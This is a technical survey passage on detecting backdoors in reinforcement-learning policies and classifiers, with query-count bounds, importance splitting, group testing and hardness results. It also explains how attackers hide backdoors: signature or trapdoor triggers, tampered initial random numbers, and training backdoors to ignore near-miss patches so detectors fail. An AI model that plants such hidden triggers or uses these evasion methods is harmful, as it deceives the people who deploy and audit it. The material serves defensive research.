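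The random function's earlier values must give no clue to its later ones. A straight line with a random slope and height fails this requirement after two queries. Its height at one point doesn't help predict its height at another, but two heights determine the whole line. Srivastava uses polynomials with m random coefficients over a finite field, so that the values at any m inputs are independent. Each of m queries then has a chance ε of hitting the trigger, whatever the tester has learned from the others, so the chance that at least one hits it is at most mε.

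If no query hits the trigger, the answers are the same as those of a safe policy. The expected error for some policy in this family is therefore at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε where the passive bound has δ. A random set of inputs that covers a fraction ε of the test situations also covers, on average, a fraction ε of the deployment situations. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, the guaranteed error is only about 0.0002, although the chance of finding the trigger is at most 10%. Srivastava has to add cryptographic assumptions to get a wide gap between ε and δ against an adaptive tester.

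The theorem also relies on an unstated condition that deployment involves far more situations than the tester can query. If the robot will only meet ten situations, a tester can query all ten and know the risk exactly, but the formula would still give a positive error. The paper's extension to triggers with a partial effect has a more serious fault. Its adaptive bound falls to zero for a trigger at full strength, where the main theorem gives a positive value, so a tester should not use this bound.

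Srivastava describes the results as limits for worst-case policies and does not claim that trained models typically behave this way. Inputs close to a hashed trigger are no more likely than any others to activate the backdoor. In Guo and colleagues' smoothness test, inputs close to the trigger were more likely to activate it, and on policies like those, a tester who uses such inputs to guide the search can have a much better chance of detection than mε.

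### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Rare-event simulation methods reach such situations sooner. Suppose the triangle lies in a back room that the robot enters only when the main aisle, the side aisle and the ramp are all blocked. Each is blocked independently on one trip in ten, so ε is 0.001. In 3,000 ordinary simulated trips, the robot would enter the room about three times.

With importance splitting, the tester works in rounds:

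1. Run 1,000 trips and save the simulator's state in each of the hundred or so where the robot finds the main aisle blocked.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random events, and save the hundred or so that also find the side aisle blocked.
3. Start another 1,000 runs from there. In about a hundred of them the ramp is blocked too, and the robot enters the back room.

The tester has used 3,000 partial trips and seen the triangle about a hundred times instead of three. The method also estimates ε as the product of the success rates in the three rounds, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. Search methods such as Plan2Cleanse find inputs that cause failures but do not show how often those inputs would arise on their own.

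The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six rounds, each with a probability of one in ten, for a total of 6,000 runs. If the results of the rounds were independent, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 23% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. But the real gain is smaller because runs that share a saved state resemble each other.

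*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies the method to network failures and stores a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to restart. For a recurrent policy, the checkpoint has to include the policy's memory. A tester with only a physical robot cannot save and copy the robot's state this way.

### The signal that splitting needs

To know which runs to copy, the tester needs a score that measures progress towards the rare event. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) writes the general calculation for a score s with rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K:

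P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The tester can estimate each factor from a moderate number of samples if neighbouring levels are close together. According to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), an ideal score ranks unfinished runs by their chance of reaching the event. In the warehouse, the number of blocked routes ranks runs this way, but only a tester who already suspects the back room would think to count them.

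When the trigger is unknown, the score must come from the policy's own responses. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) used splitting to test whether random disturbances cause a classifier to fail more often than a critical rate. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) then applied splitting to backdoors in image classifiers. Its method assesses whether a classifier has a backdoor, reconstructs the trigger, and uses the reconstruction to clean suspicious inputs during operation. The method needs no access to the weights and works with the classifier's raw scores, its probabilities or just its top label.

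For a patch trigger, a search of this kind could start from random patches and score each by how strongly it pushes pictures towards one label. The tester would keep the best tenth, make slightly altered copies, and repeat. The classifier's probabilities provide a graded score. If the classifier returns only its top label, the tester can still get a graded score from the share of pictures that a patch sends to the same label. *DeBackdoor*, another detector for classifiers, searches for triggers with a smoothed version of this success rate.

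Le Roux and colleagues tested REStore on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces, not on reinforcement-learning policies. For a policy, the obvious score is the return the agent loses, which Chen and colleagues already use to guide their tree search. A tester could copy the simulated games in which the opponent's moves have reduced the agent's return the most, then continue the copies with new moves.

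How much splitting the search helps depends on whether partly correct triggers do any harm. For the ten-move trigger with five options per move, if each correct move harmed the agent slightly, the tester could search in ten rounds with a one-in-five chance each. If only the complete sequence has an effect, splitting does not shorten the search.

A misleading score can be worse than no score. If the robot loses a little return in a crowded aisle but the triangle is in an empty one, the tester will keep copying runs from the crowded aisle and drop the runs heading for the triangle. The estimated failure rate will then usually be zero, as it would be for a clean robot.

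## When the answers to queries shorten the search

The M/D bound for a hidden trigger assumes that each sample is noisy and concerns only one candidate. Exact queries remove the noise by revealing the policy's full action probabilities in a state. The tester may still have to try nearly every candidate, depending on how many of the possible policies a single answer can rule out.

### One policy per answer

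Suppose the tester knows that the robot runs one of M equally likely policies and has to work out which. Shihab and colleagues say that the policies have b-sparse signatures if, in every state, all but at most b of them give the same answer, called the background answer. In a warehouse with 1,024 floor squares, for example, there might be 1,024 backdoored policies that drive the robot identically, except that each turns left on a different square. On each square, 1,023 of the policies give the background answer, so b is 1.

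With b-sparse signatures, a tester who makes n queries names the right policy with probability at most

(nb + 1)/M.

To see why, count the policies that the queries could have exposed. Each query exposes at most b, so n queries expose at most nb of the M. The robot runs one of these with probability at most nb/M, and in that case the tester may well identify it. Otherwise every answer is a background answer, at least M − nb policies fit the record equally well, and the tester can only guess. The guess is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb), which gives

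nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

Choosing the queries at random does not help, because the bound holds for every sequence of random choices and therefore for their average.

To be right with probability 1 − δ, a tester needs at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries. For the 1,024 squares and 90% success, the minimum is 921 queries. If each robot also turned left on three neighbouring squares, so that every square exposed four robots, the minimum would fall to 231. If the tester only has to decide whether the robot is backdoored at all, the same counting gives α + η ≥ 1 − nb/M. When b = 1, this is the coverage bound for strong triggers.

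Shihab and colleagues built a hidden-branch environment in which the best possible tester exactly matches the bound. The agent starts each run by entering one of M corridors at random. Both of its actions move it to the next step of the corridor and earn a reward of 1, so every policy earns full return. Policy i takes action 1 throughout corridor i and action 0 in all the others. The tester's best strategy is to query one state in each corridor until action 1 turns up, and to guess if the queries run out first. With 1,024 corridors, this takes 921 queries for 90% success. A tester who could only watch the agent would need about 2,360 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it take action 1, because the agent would often enter the same corridor more than once.

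The result also depends on how precisely the tester must know the policy. A policy's occupancy is the share of its discounted time spent on each combination of state and action. With 1,024 corridors, the occupancies of any two policies are 0.12% apart in total variation. If the tester only had to describe the agent's behaviour to within 1%, any of the policies would be an acceptable answer, and no queries would be needed. Shihab and colleagues require enough accuracy that only the correct policy is acceptable. That standard makes sense if an attacker can steer the agent into the one corridor that matters.

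### Thousands of routes in 14 queries

A large number of possible policies does not by itself make the search long. Shihab and colleagues' other example is an 8×8 grid, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. The shortest routes have seven moves right and seven moves down in any order, so there are 3,432 of them, all with the same return. The tester asks for the action at the start, goes to the square it leads to, asks again, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. (Thirteen are enough, since the last move is always forced.)

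| Environment | Possible policies M | log₂ M | Exact queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch, 16 corridors | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Hidden branch, 1,024 corridors | 1,024 | 10 | 921 |
| 4×4 grid | 20 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 8×8 grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | 14 |

The figures for the hidden branch are for 90% success, and those for the grids are for certainty.

An answer with two possible values can at best halve the list of policies, so the tester always needs at least log₂ M such answers to be certain. The grid comes close to this minimum. At the start, half of the routes go right and half go down, so the first answer removes 1,716 of them. The sparse-signature theorem with b = 1,716 gives a lower bound of only two queries, so it does not rule out such a fast search. In the hidden-branch environment, the first answer is almost certain to be "action 0", which removes only one of 1,024 policies. The first answer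 about a corridor provides on average 0.011 of the 10 bits the tester needs, compared with 1 of 11.7 bits in the grid.

The grid is easy to test because the tester only needs to find the agent's normal route. Suppose the warehouse robot follows one of these routes but turns away when it sees a blue triangle. A square with a triangle on it is a different state from the same square without one, and a tester who follows the route never queries the state with the triangle. Fourteen queries would identify the robot's normal route but give no information about the triangle.

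Shihab and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a tester who starts with a complete list of the possible behaviours. If the tester has a set of states that includes, for every two policies on the list, at least one state where they differ, querying each state in the set once is enough. The guarantee requires that the robot's policy match one on the list in all of those states and be close to it everywhere else. A robot with a trigger nobody listed can break this condition. Shihab and colleagues do not claim that anyone can produce such a list efficiently, and for some environments producing it may itself take exponential work.

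### Equal statistics and unequal searches

A tester cannot always predict the length of a search from how informative each query is on its own, measured in bits. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows this with an example using image classifiers. The tester knows that the classifier is one of 24 and has 24 candidate patches, each of which works on exactly one of the classifiers. A query pastes a patch onto a fixed picture and returns the predicted label. Label 0 is the attacker's target, and labels 1 to 4 are ordinary answers, right or wrong. The tester has to name a patch that works on the classifier being tested.

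Hwang and Seok define two families of 24 classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Each patch works on the corresponding classifier in both families. For every patch, the number of classifiers that return each label is also the same, so a single query carries the same information in both. The families differ only in which classifiers return each non-target label.

In both families, 16 of the classifiers form a core, and eight of the patches split this core evenly, with eight classifiers returning label 1 and eight returning label 2. If the core classifiers in FAST are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, each of these patches reveals one digit of the number, so four patches, one for each digit, reveal all of it. In SLOW, the first patch also splits the core evenly, but the second gives nearly the same split, so six of the eight remaining classifiers give the same answer to it. After that, the tester can remove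 only one classifier at a time. The table shows how many classifiers remain possible when the answers are as unhelpful as possible.

| Queries made | FAST | SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 3 |
| 6 | – | 2 |
| 7 | – | 1 |

The best possible tester therefore needs 4 queries for FAST and 7 for SLOW. With 48 classifiers it needs 5 and 15, and with 3,072 it would need 11 and 1,023. Allowing a 10% failure rate with 48 classifiers saves at most one of SLOW's 15 queries and none of FAST's 5.

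The difference disappears if the tester learns only whether the answer was the target label, because all of FAST's advantage comes from distinguishing among the other labels. With only yes-or-no answers, each patch gets a "yes" from one classifier and a "no" from all the others, so b is 1 in both families. The tester then needs 23 queries for 24 classifiers and 47 for 48, as the sparse-signature bound requires for certainty.

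Hwang and Seok then trained real networks to behave like the two families, using ordinary photographs and 4×4 patches in the corner. All 6,048 answers matched the design, and the lowest accuracy on unpatched pictures was 94.5%, against 95.1% for the clean network they started from. This shows that networks can have such patterns of answers, but not that backdoors have them when nobody has trained the wrong labels on purpose.

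Hwang and Seok's test of more conventional backdoors gives little reason to expect the extra labels to shorten the search. They tested one search method on three kinds of backdoored classifier, with 24 classifiers of each kind, and ran it on each classifier five times with the labels and five times without. The first kind had a plain patch trigger. After 32,768 queries, the search had found a working patch in 107 of 120 trials with the labels and 104 of 120 without them. For the second kind, designed to make the trigger harder to reconstruct, it succeeded in 9 trials with the labels and 10 without. For the third, which the attacker had trained to ignore patches with one pixel missing, it never succeeded. An ideal tester can never do worse with more informative answers, so these results may reflect the search method as much as the backdoors. Hwang and Seok also developed the method on the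 same classifiers, and they present the results as descriptive only.

### What a policy's answers would have to reveal

The query counts for FAST and SLOW also apply to another system if every query gets the same answer as in the design and the same triggers count as functional. A policy could in principle meet the first condition, because its actions can serve as the labels and an exact query returns sets of probabilities, which can take many more values than five labels.

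The harder requirement is that the answers to wrong candidates depend on which candidate is right. In the noisy hidden-trigger model, the tester learns only that a wrong candidate is wrong. A search like FAST would need the robot's probability of going forward beside a red circle to vary with its real trigger, for example 0.61 if the trigger were a triangle and 0.60 if it were a square. The gradual fall in failures around a planted action sequence provides this kind of information, but only for candidates near the trigger.

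The tester must also know how to interpret the traces. Hwang and Seok's tester has the full table of answers in advance. Someone testing the warehouse robot could build a similar table by planting triggers in their own robots, but the table might differ if the attacker used a different training method. If the tester sees only sampled actions, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take tens of thousands of samples. Finally, a trigger that changes one action may not ruin the episode, so the tester has to use complete rollouts to check which candidates are functional.

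### When many candidates work

So far each policy has had one trigger. In a variant of FAST and SLOW, every classifier has two working patches and shares each of them with a neighbour. With 48 classifiers, the tester needs 4 queries for FAST, 8 for SLOW, and 23 with yes-or-no answers. Doubling the number of working patches roughly halves the SLOW and yes-or-no searches, because the tester can look for a patch that works on all the remaining classifiers without having to identify the classifier.

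If a fixed share of the candidates works, the length of the list stops mattering. Let a candidate's success rate be the share of test situations in which it sets off the hidden behaviour, and call it functional if that rate is at least some threshold τ. Let f be the share of candidates that are functional. Hwang and Seok consider a tester who draws L candidates at random, tries each of them r times in fresh situations, and returns any whose measured success rate reaches τ. If no candidate's true rate lies within a margin μ of the threshold, the tester fails with probability at most

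(1 − f)^L + 2L exp(−2rμ²).

The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates is functional. The second limits the chance of putting any of them on the wrong side of the threshold. To keep each term below δ/2, the tester can take

L = ln(2/δ)/f and r = ln(4L/δ)/(2μ²),

both rounded up. Suppose 1% of candidates work, the margin is 0.1 and the tester accepts a 5% risk of failure. Then L = ln 40/0.01, or 369 candidates, and r = ln 29,520/0.02, or 515 tests each. The total is about 190,000 tests, whether the full list has ten thousand entries or ten billion.

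On a physical robot, 190,000 one-minute trips would take 132 days, but as with any scan, the tester can avoid most of them by dropping poor candidates early. If the threshold is 50% and the margin is 0.1, functional candidates succeed at least 60% of the time and the others at most 40%. The tester adds 1 to a candidate's score for each success and subtracts 1 for each failure, drops the candidate at −8 and accepts it at +19. Even if all the useless candidates succeed 40% of the time, this method finds a functional trigger after about 4,200 tests on average, with less than a 5% chance of returning a wrong one. If they never succeed, the tester drops each one after eight tests, and the average is below 1,000.

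The assumption about f matters far more than the statistics. Random search results in the Plan2Cleanse comparison imply that about 0.09% of sequences worked on the ants and 0.003% on the humanoids, if each episode tried one new sequence and all seeds were alike. The formula then gives about 4,200 and 121,000 candidates instead of 369. If only one of M candidates is a functional trigger, f is 1/M and L is 3.7 × M, so the tester again has to try nearly every candidate.

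A gradual trigger increases f but violates the margin condition, because some candidates near the planted trigger will have success rates close to any threshold. The tester can avoid this problem by accepting any candidate with a success rate above 40% but guaranteeing to find only those above 60%. If the tester tries 369 candidates and none work, functional triggers probably make up less than 1% of the list, but a list of ten thousand could still contain 99 of them.

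### Testing several candidates at once

A tester could also use fewer queries by putting many candidates into each one. Group testing began in the 1940s, when the US army had to screen large numbers of recruits for syphilis. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe Robert Dorfman's idea of mixing blood from many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, while a positive result means that at least one is infected, and further tests can identify who.

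For the warehouse robot, the tester would paint all 64 candidate markings within view. If the robot behaves normally, none of them is a trigger. If it misbehaves, the tester covers half the markings and tests again, keeps the half that must contain the trigger, and repeats. Six halvings reduce 64 candidates to one, and 20 would do the same for a million. The tester can also choose each pool of markings in advance by numbering the markings in binary and, for each digit, painting all those with a 1 in that place. This is how the patches in FAST identify a classifier. One answer about a pool of 32 markings can expose 32 policies, so b in the sparse-signature theorem is 32 instead of 1.

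Noise makes each pooled test longer but leaves the logarithm in place. If a test gives the wrong result with probability u, then finding one trigger among M takes at least about

log₂ M / (1 − h(u)), where h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u),

tests. *An Efficient Algorithm for Capacity-Approaching Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2019) gives the general version for several defective items. At u = 0.11, h(u) is about one half, so the minimum doubles, from 6 to 12 for 64 candidates and from 20 to 40 for a million.

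For a weak trigger, the tester can run a Wald test on each pool. The figures here assume that D = 0.02, as for the steering shift, and that the trigger has the same effect in a pool as on its own. Finding one trigger among 64 candidates takes one test of the full set and six halvings. At about 240 samples per test, the total is 1,700, with an overall error rate of about 5%. Testing the candidates one at a time takes an average of 9,600 samples. For a million candidates, pooling takes about 6,300 samples and individual testing about 150 million. If the robot is clean, testing ends after the first pool, so the number of samples barely depends on the number of candidates.

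These savings depend on the inert markings having no effect of their own. Aldridge and colleagues call this condition "only defects matter", meaning that a test's result depends on the number of defective items in the pool and not on the pool's size. They mention cases where it fails and no choice of pools keeps the number of tests near the logarithm of the number of items. The robot has probably never seen a floor covered with 64 symbols. If each added marking had a 1% chance of confusing a clean robot, a pool of 64 would do so 47% of the time. Smaller pools reduce this risk. Dorfman's original scheme would use eight pools of eight, each of which would confuse a clean robot 8% of the time, and then test the members of a positive pool one by one, for at most 16 tests.

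The trigger also has to work when other patterns are present. Two patches that belong in the same corner of the screen cannot appear there together, and a triangle may have less effect when it is one shape among many. An attacker can deliberately weaken the trigger's effect in such combinations. The backdoors that ignored patches with a missing pixel were trained on correctly labeled near-misses, and the same technique could teach a robot to ignore a triangle with other markings around it.

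Pooling is impossible when the trigger is a single complete state. The robot can stand on only one square at a time, and the screen can show only one frame, so each query can test only one candidate. This is why b stays at 1 in the corridors of the hidden-branch environment. Action sequences can't be pooled either, because an opponent can make only one move at a time.

A whole rollout passes through many states, so it resembles a pooled test. Aldridge and colleagues discuss group testing for computer networks, where each test must follow a path through a graph. If a message fails to arrive, some machine along its path is faulty. Random paths work well on graphs where a random walk soon reaches every part, and the number of tests grows only slowly with the number of machines. A tester who sees only the return of each rollout could use this approach to find triggers that ruin the return. But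 a tester who also sees the actions already gets a separate answer from every state, so pooling adds nothing. The policy also chooses much of the path. In the hidden-branch environment, no path enters two corridors, so one rollout can test at most one candidate.

### Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

Instead of searching a large set of policies more cleverly, an owner can try to make the set smaller before testing begins. Shihab and colleagues propose training the policy with a penalty for straying from a trusted reference policy. Let V be the policy's return on a scale from 0 to 1, d its occupancy, and d₀ the occupancy of the reference. Training then maximises

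V − λ TV(d, d₀),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference earns the best possible return V*, and training ends within a small slack s of the reference's score. The reference pays no penalty, so its score is V*, and therefore

V − λ TV(d, d₀) ≥ V* − s.

V cannot exceed V*, so TV(d, d₀) ≤ s/λ. If λ is large enough, the only policies left behave almost exactly like the reference, and the tester has nothing to tell apart. Training often also rewards randomness in the policy, but this does not have the same effect, because two deterministic policies with the same return would still tie.

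Shihab and colleagues checked the theorem on a 6×6 grid with 252 shortest routes. Their reference goes five squares right and then five down, and the slack is 0.01.

| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

At λ = 0.05, the one remaining alternative turns downward one square early and rejoins the reference two moves later. It differs from the reference in two of ten steps, a distance of 0.2.

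Policies that differ only in rare situations need a much heavier penalty. In the hidden-branch environment with 1,024 corridors, the policies are only 0.12% apart, so λ has to exceed 8 with the same slack. At that weight, an update that changed 1% of the robot's occupancy would have to raise its return by more than 8 percentage points to be worth making. The penalty would rule out most useful updates along with the backdoors.

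The reference policy is the harder requirement to meet. It has to be free of backdoors, which is what the tester wanted to establish about the new policy, and the theorem also assumes that no policy earns a higher return. An owner with such a reference could deploy it instead of the new policy. If the reference falls short of the best return by an amount g, the same argument bounds the distance by (s + g)/λ. With g = 0.05, s = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the owner needs a heavier penalty when departing from the reference could raise the return most. Shihab and colleagues add that large systems would need a reliable way to estimate the distance between occupancies.

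The penalty also constrains only developers who train with it. A buyer can ask a seller to use it but would then have to check the result, and occupancy gives no information about states the robot never reaches. If the training warehouse has no blue triangles, a robot that copies the reference everywhere else has an occupancy distance of zero, no matter what it does beside a triangle.

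## Obstacles that more samples do not remove

Clever search orders, pooled tests and trusted reference policies only reduce the number of samples needed, so a tester with enough robot time could do without them. Other obstacles remain however long the robot runs. If the tester knows nothing about what the attacker might have done, no particular pattern counts as evidence. Evidence may also exist but take too much computation to find. Even a tester who can read the weights may have no recordings of the situations in which the trigger occurs. Most of the theorems on these obstacles concern classifiers, and how much these results matter for a trained policy depends on their assumptions.

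### An attacker the tester knows nothing about

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a question about training data. The training set starts as N independent samples, each an input with its label. An attacker may replace a fraction of them with poisoned samples, and a standard algorithm then trains a model on the result. The tester receives the model and some extra clean samples, and must decide whether the attacker interfered. Let r be the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so that guessing gives r = 1/2.

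A universal detector has to keep r low for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that are far enough apart. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least 1 − κ, where κ is a small overlap such as 0.001. They also help the tester by handing over the training data and the exact clean distribution. Even so, if a sample can take K different values, a universal detector needs

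N ≥ √(c²/4 + (κK − 1)c) − c/2, where c = ln(1/(2r)).

For large K this is about √(κKc). A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean samples are spread evenly over all K values, and the attacker picks a random 0.1% of the values and draws every sample from those. The two distributions hardly overlap, but the tester doesn't know which values the attacker picked. Until a value repeats, the samples look the same with or without the attack. As in the birthday paradox, the first repeat under the attack takes on the order of √(κK) samples. If K is infinite, values may never repeat, and for every detector there is an attack against which it does no better than guessing.

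CIFAR10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each value has 256 possible levels, so K is 256³⁰⁷². For r = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training samples. The number of clean samples the tester holds does not appear in the bound, so collecting more doesn't help. Querying the model doesn't help either, because its weights contain no information about the attack beyond what is in the training data, which the tester already has.

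The paper is about supervised learning. Its definitions would also fit a policy that imitates independent recordings of states and actions, but an exploring agent's samples depend on one another and on its earlier choices. Pichler and colleagues extend the bound to flagging a single input at run time, so the same obstacle applies to a universal monitor.

### What an assumption about the trigger changes

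The theorem applies to detectors that must work against every attack. A tester who knows both the clean and the poisoned distribution needs only a few samples for an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. Suppose the attacker poisons a tenth of the data and κ is 0.001. Then some set of values contains at least 99.9% of poisoned samples and at most 0.1% of clean ones. If the tester checks 50 training samples and reports an attack when any of them falls in this set, the false-alarm rate is below 5% and the miss rate is below 1%.

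Testers rarely know that much, but weaker assumptions also narrow the range of possible attacks. Neural Cleanse assumes that a small patch forces one label, the search methods assume that the trigger lowers the return, and BIRD assumes that the attacker has inflated the predicted returns. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need assumptions like these and do not claim that such detectors fail. They also prove that clean samples become useful again if a detector can learn to recognise the remaining attacks as foreign. With enough clean samples, a tester with access to the training data can then do almost as well as one who knows both distributions.

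An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can work around it. In a toy example, Pichler and colleagues use a detector that examines labelled points in a plane along only one direction. The attacker poisons about half of 150 samples, flipping their labels and shifting the points so that their distribution along that direction stays the same. The detector finds nothing unusual (a p-value of 0.24), although the poisoned data changes where the trained classifier draws its boundary. Similarly, a search for lost return misses the robot that takes an equally short route past an open door, because the detour doesn't reduce its return.

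PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse found triggers, which shows that a detector with the right assumption can readily find backdoors trained into reinforcement-learning policies. An attack that evades one of these detectors is not evidence of the universal limit, because a detector with a different assumption may still catch it.

### Triggers that only the attacker can produce

Cryptography lets an attacker hide a trigger even from a tester who knows the general method. A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Forging a signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such a scheme to add a backdoor to any given classifier, so that the classifier changes its answer when the input contains a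 valid signature. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the seller can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

For the warehouse robot, the trigger could be a printed code on the floor whose second half is a valid signature of the first half. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible search will find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, however many codes the tester prints. A nearly valid signature has no effect, so a guided search gets no feedback when it is close. Even a tester who has seen some of the attacker's codes can't make a new one. This construction only hides the backdoor from testers who query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

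Srivastava builds a similar trigger from a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input consists of two n-bit strings, x and y, and the trigger is present when f(y) = x. In testing, both strings are random, so the trigger appears with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor reads x and supplies the matching y, so the trigger is always present. No efficient tester without the trapdoor can tell the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than guessing.

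This theorem holds only if the tester cannot evaluate f, as Srivastava acknowledges. A tester who could evaluate f could choose any y, compute x = f(y) and have a working trigger. The condition is plausible when the model is available only as a service, but it may fail when the tester has the weights, because the network itself has to compute f. Goldwasser and colleagues' signatures do not need this condition, because knowing how to check a signature does not help anyone forge one.

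The condition is so strong that the attacker hardly needs cryptography. A fixed, secret 128-bit password would also defeat a tester who can only query the model, because a trillion guesses would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding it. The trapdoor function has the advantage that each x needs its own y, so an owner who records one triggered input can't reuse its y with a different x.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for two-label classifiers, and Srivastava proves one for a general model that maps inputs to outputs. A deterministic policy with two actions is a two-label classifier of states, so the signature construction should also hide a backdoor from a tester who queries one state at a time. Neither paper reports training such a policy.

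### Backdoors that open weights do not reveal

Reading the weights does not always reveal a backdoor. Training usually starts from random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, while running the agreed training algorithm on clean data. The attacker plants a pattern in the numbers and can later use it to change the answer for any input.

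The tester may see the weights, the training data and the random numbers. To tell those random numbers from honest ones efficiently, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns high-dimensional lattices. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it resembles finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. The infeasibility of these problems is widely accepted but unproven.

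The proof covers only these two types of classifier. Policies trained with deep reinforcement learning usually have more layers and a different training algorithm, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them. A buyer can block this attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the seller ran the agreed algorithm. However, Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving the training was honest would take the seller considerably more work than the training itself. The check also does little to protect a buyer who relies on the seller to design the training. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based ones can be made to survive it.

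### Proving that no trigger exists

A tester who has the policy's weights might try to prove whether it has a backdoor instead of sampling. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyses how hard this is for ReLU networks. The tester specifies which part of the input the patch covers, a finite list of values for each pixel, the set of allowed inputs and a target label. The tester must then determine whether some patch makes the network return the target label on every allowed input.

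The tester has to decide whether some patch makes the classifier give every input the target label. A 3×3 patch with 256 grey levels can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, and for each one the tester has to rule out any input that gets a different label. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of yes-or-no questions of the form "is there an x such that, for all y, a condition holds?" Complete means that every question in the class can be translated efficiently into a question about a trigger.

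The proof turns a logical game into a network. One player sets some of the variables in a formula with m clauses, and an opponent then sets the rest, trying to satisfy every clause. The patch holds the first player's variables, and the remaining inputs hold the opponent's. The network counts the satisfied clauses and returns the target label if the count is below m − ½. A trigger exists exactly when the first player can set its variables so that the opponent cannot satisfy every clause.

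Existing robustness verifiers handle questions with one layer of quantification, such as whether one particular patch works on all inputs. Wurm's result implies that no method can decide every case with a polynomial number of calls to such a verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it applies only to the worst case. The hard networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces networks like them. Wurm points out that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can still have many easy instances.

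Testers can also accept statistical evidence instead of a proof that a patch works on every input. If a patch works on all of 300 random inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it works on more than 99% of inputs. Sampling can therefore replace the second layer, the check across all inputs, but testers still have to search for the patch.

The result requires pixel values to come from a finite list, and Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when pixels can vary continuously. In the network from the proof, a pixel halfway between 0 and 1 makes a statement and its negation both count as false, so a continuous search can find a "trigger" even when no patch with permitted pixel values works. Wurm suggests that this might help explain why gradient-based methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Testers can guard against these false triggers by rounding the pixels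 to permitted values and testing the patch again.

Wurm writes about classifiers, but a policy network that scores each action and picks the highest-scoring one has the same form, so the theorem also covers patches that force such a policy to take one action in every allowed state. It does not cover triggers that unfold over several steps.

### When the defender sees the suspicious input

Because a planted backdoor may be undetectable in advance, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who also sees the input that may contain the trigger. They define a game for functions with outputs 0 and 1:

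1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing f, they could make f the unusual function and f* the ordinary one, and the defender could not tell which of the two was backdoored.

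With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. The defender trains a new function on the suspect's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones. If the new function disagrees with the suspect on the input being tested, the defender counts one vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority.

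The defender's chance of losing is then at most about 15 × ε × the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 10, this is 15% at ε = 0.001 and 0.15% at ε = 0.00001. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this setting, although it is harder to catch when a tester has to wait for it to appear. This is because the defender already has the suspicious input, and the rarer the exception, the more normal examples the defender can use to learn what the answer should have been. However, the VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of weights, so for a large network ε would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

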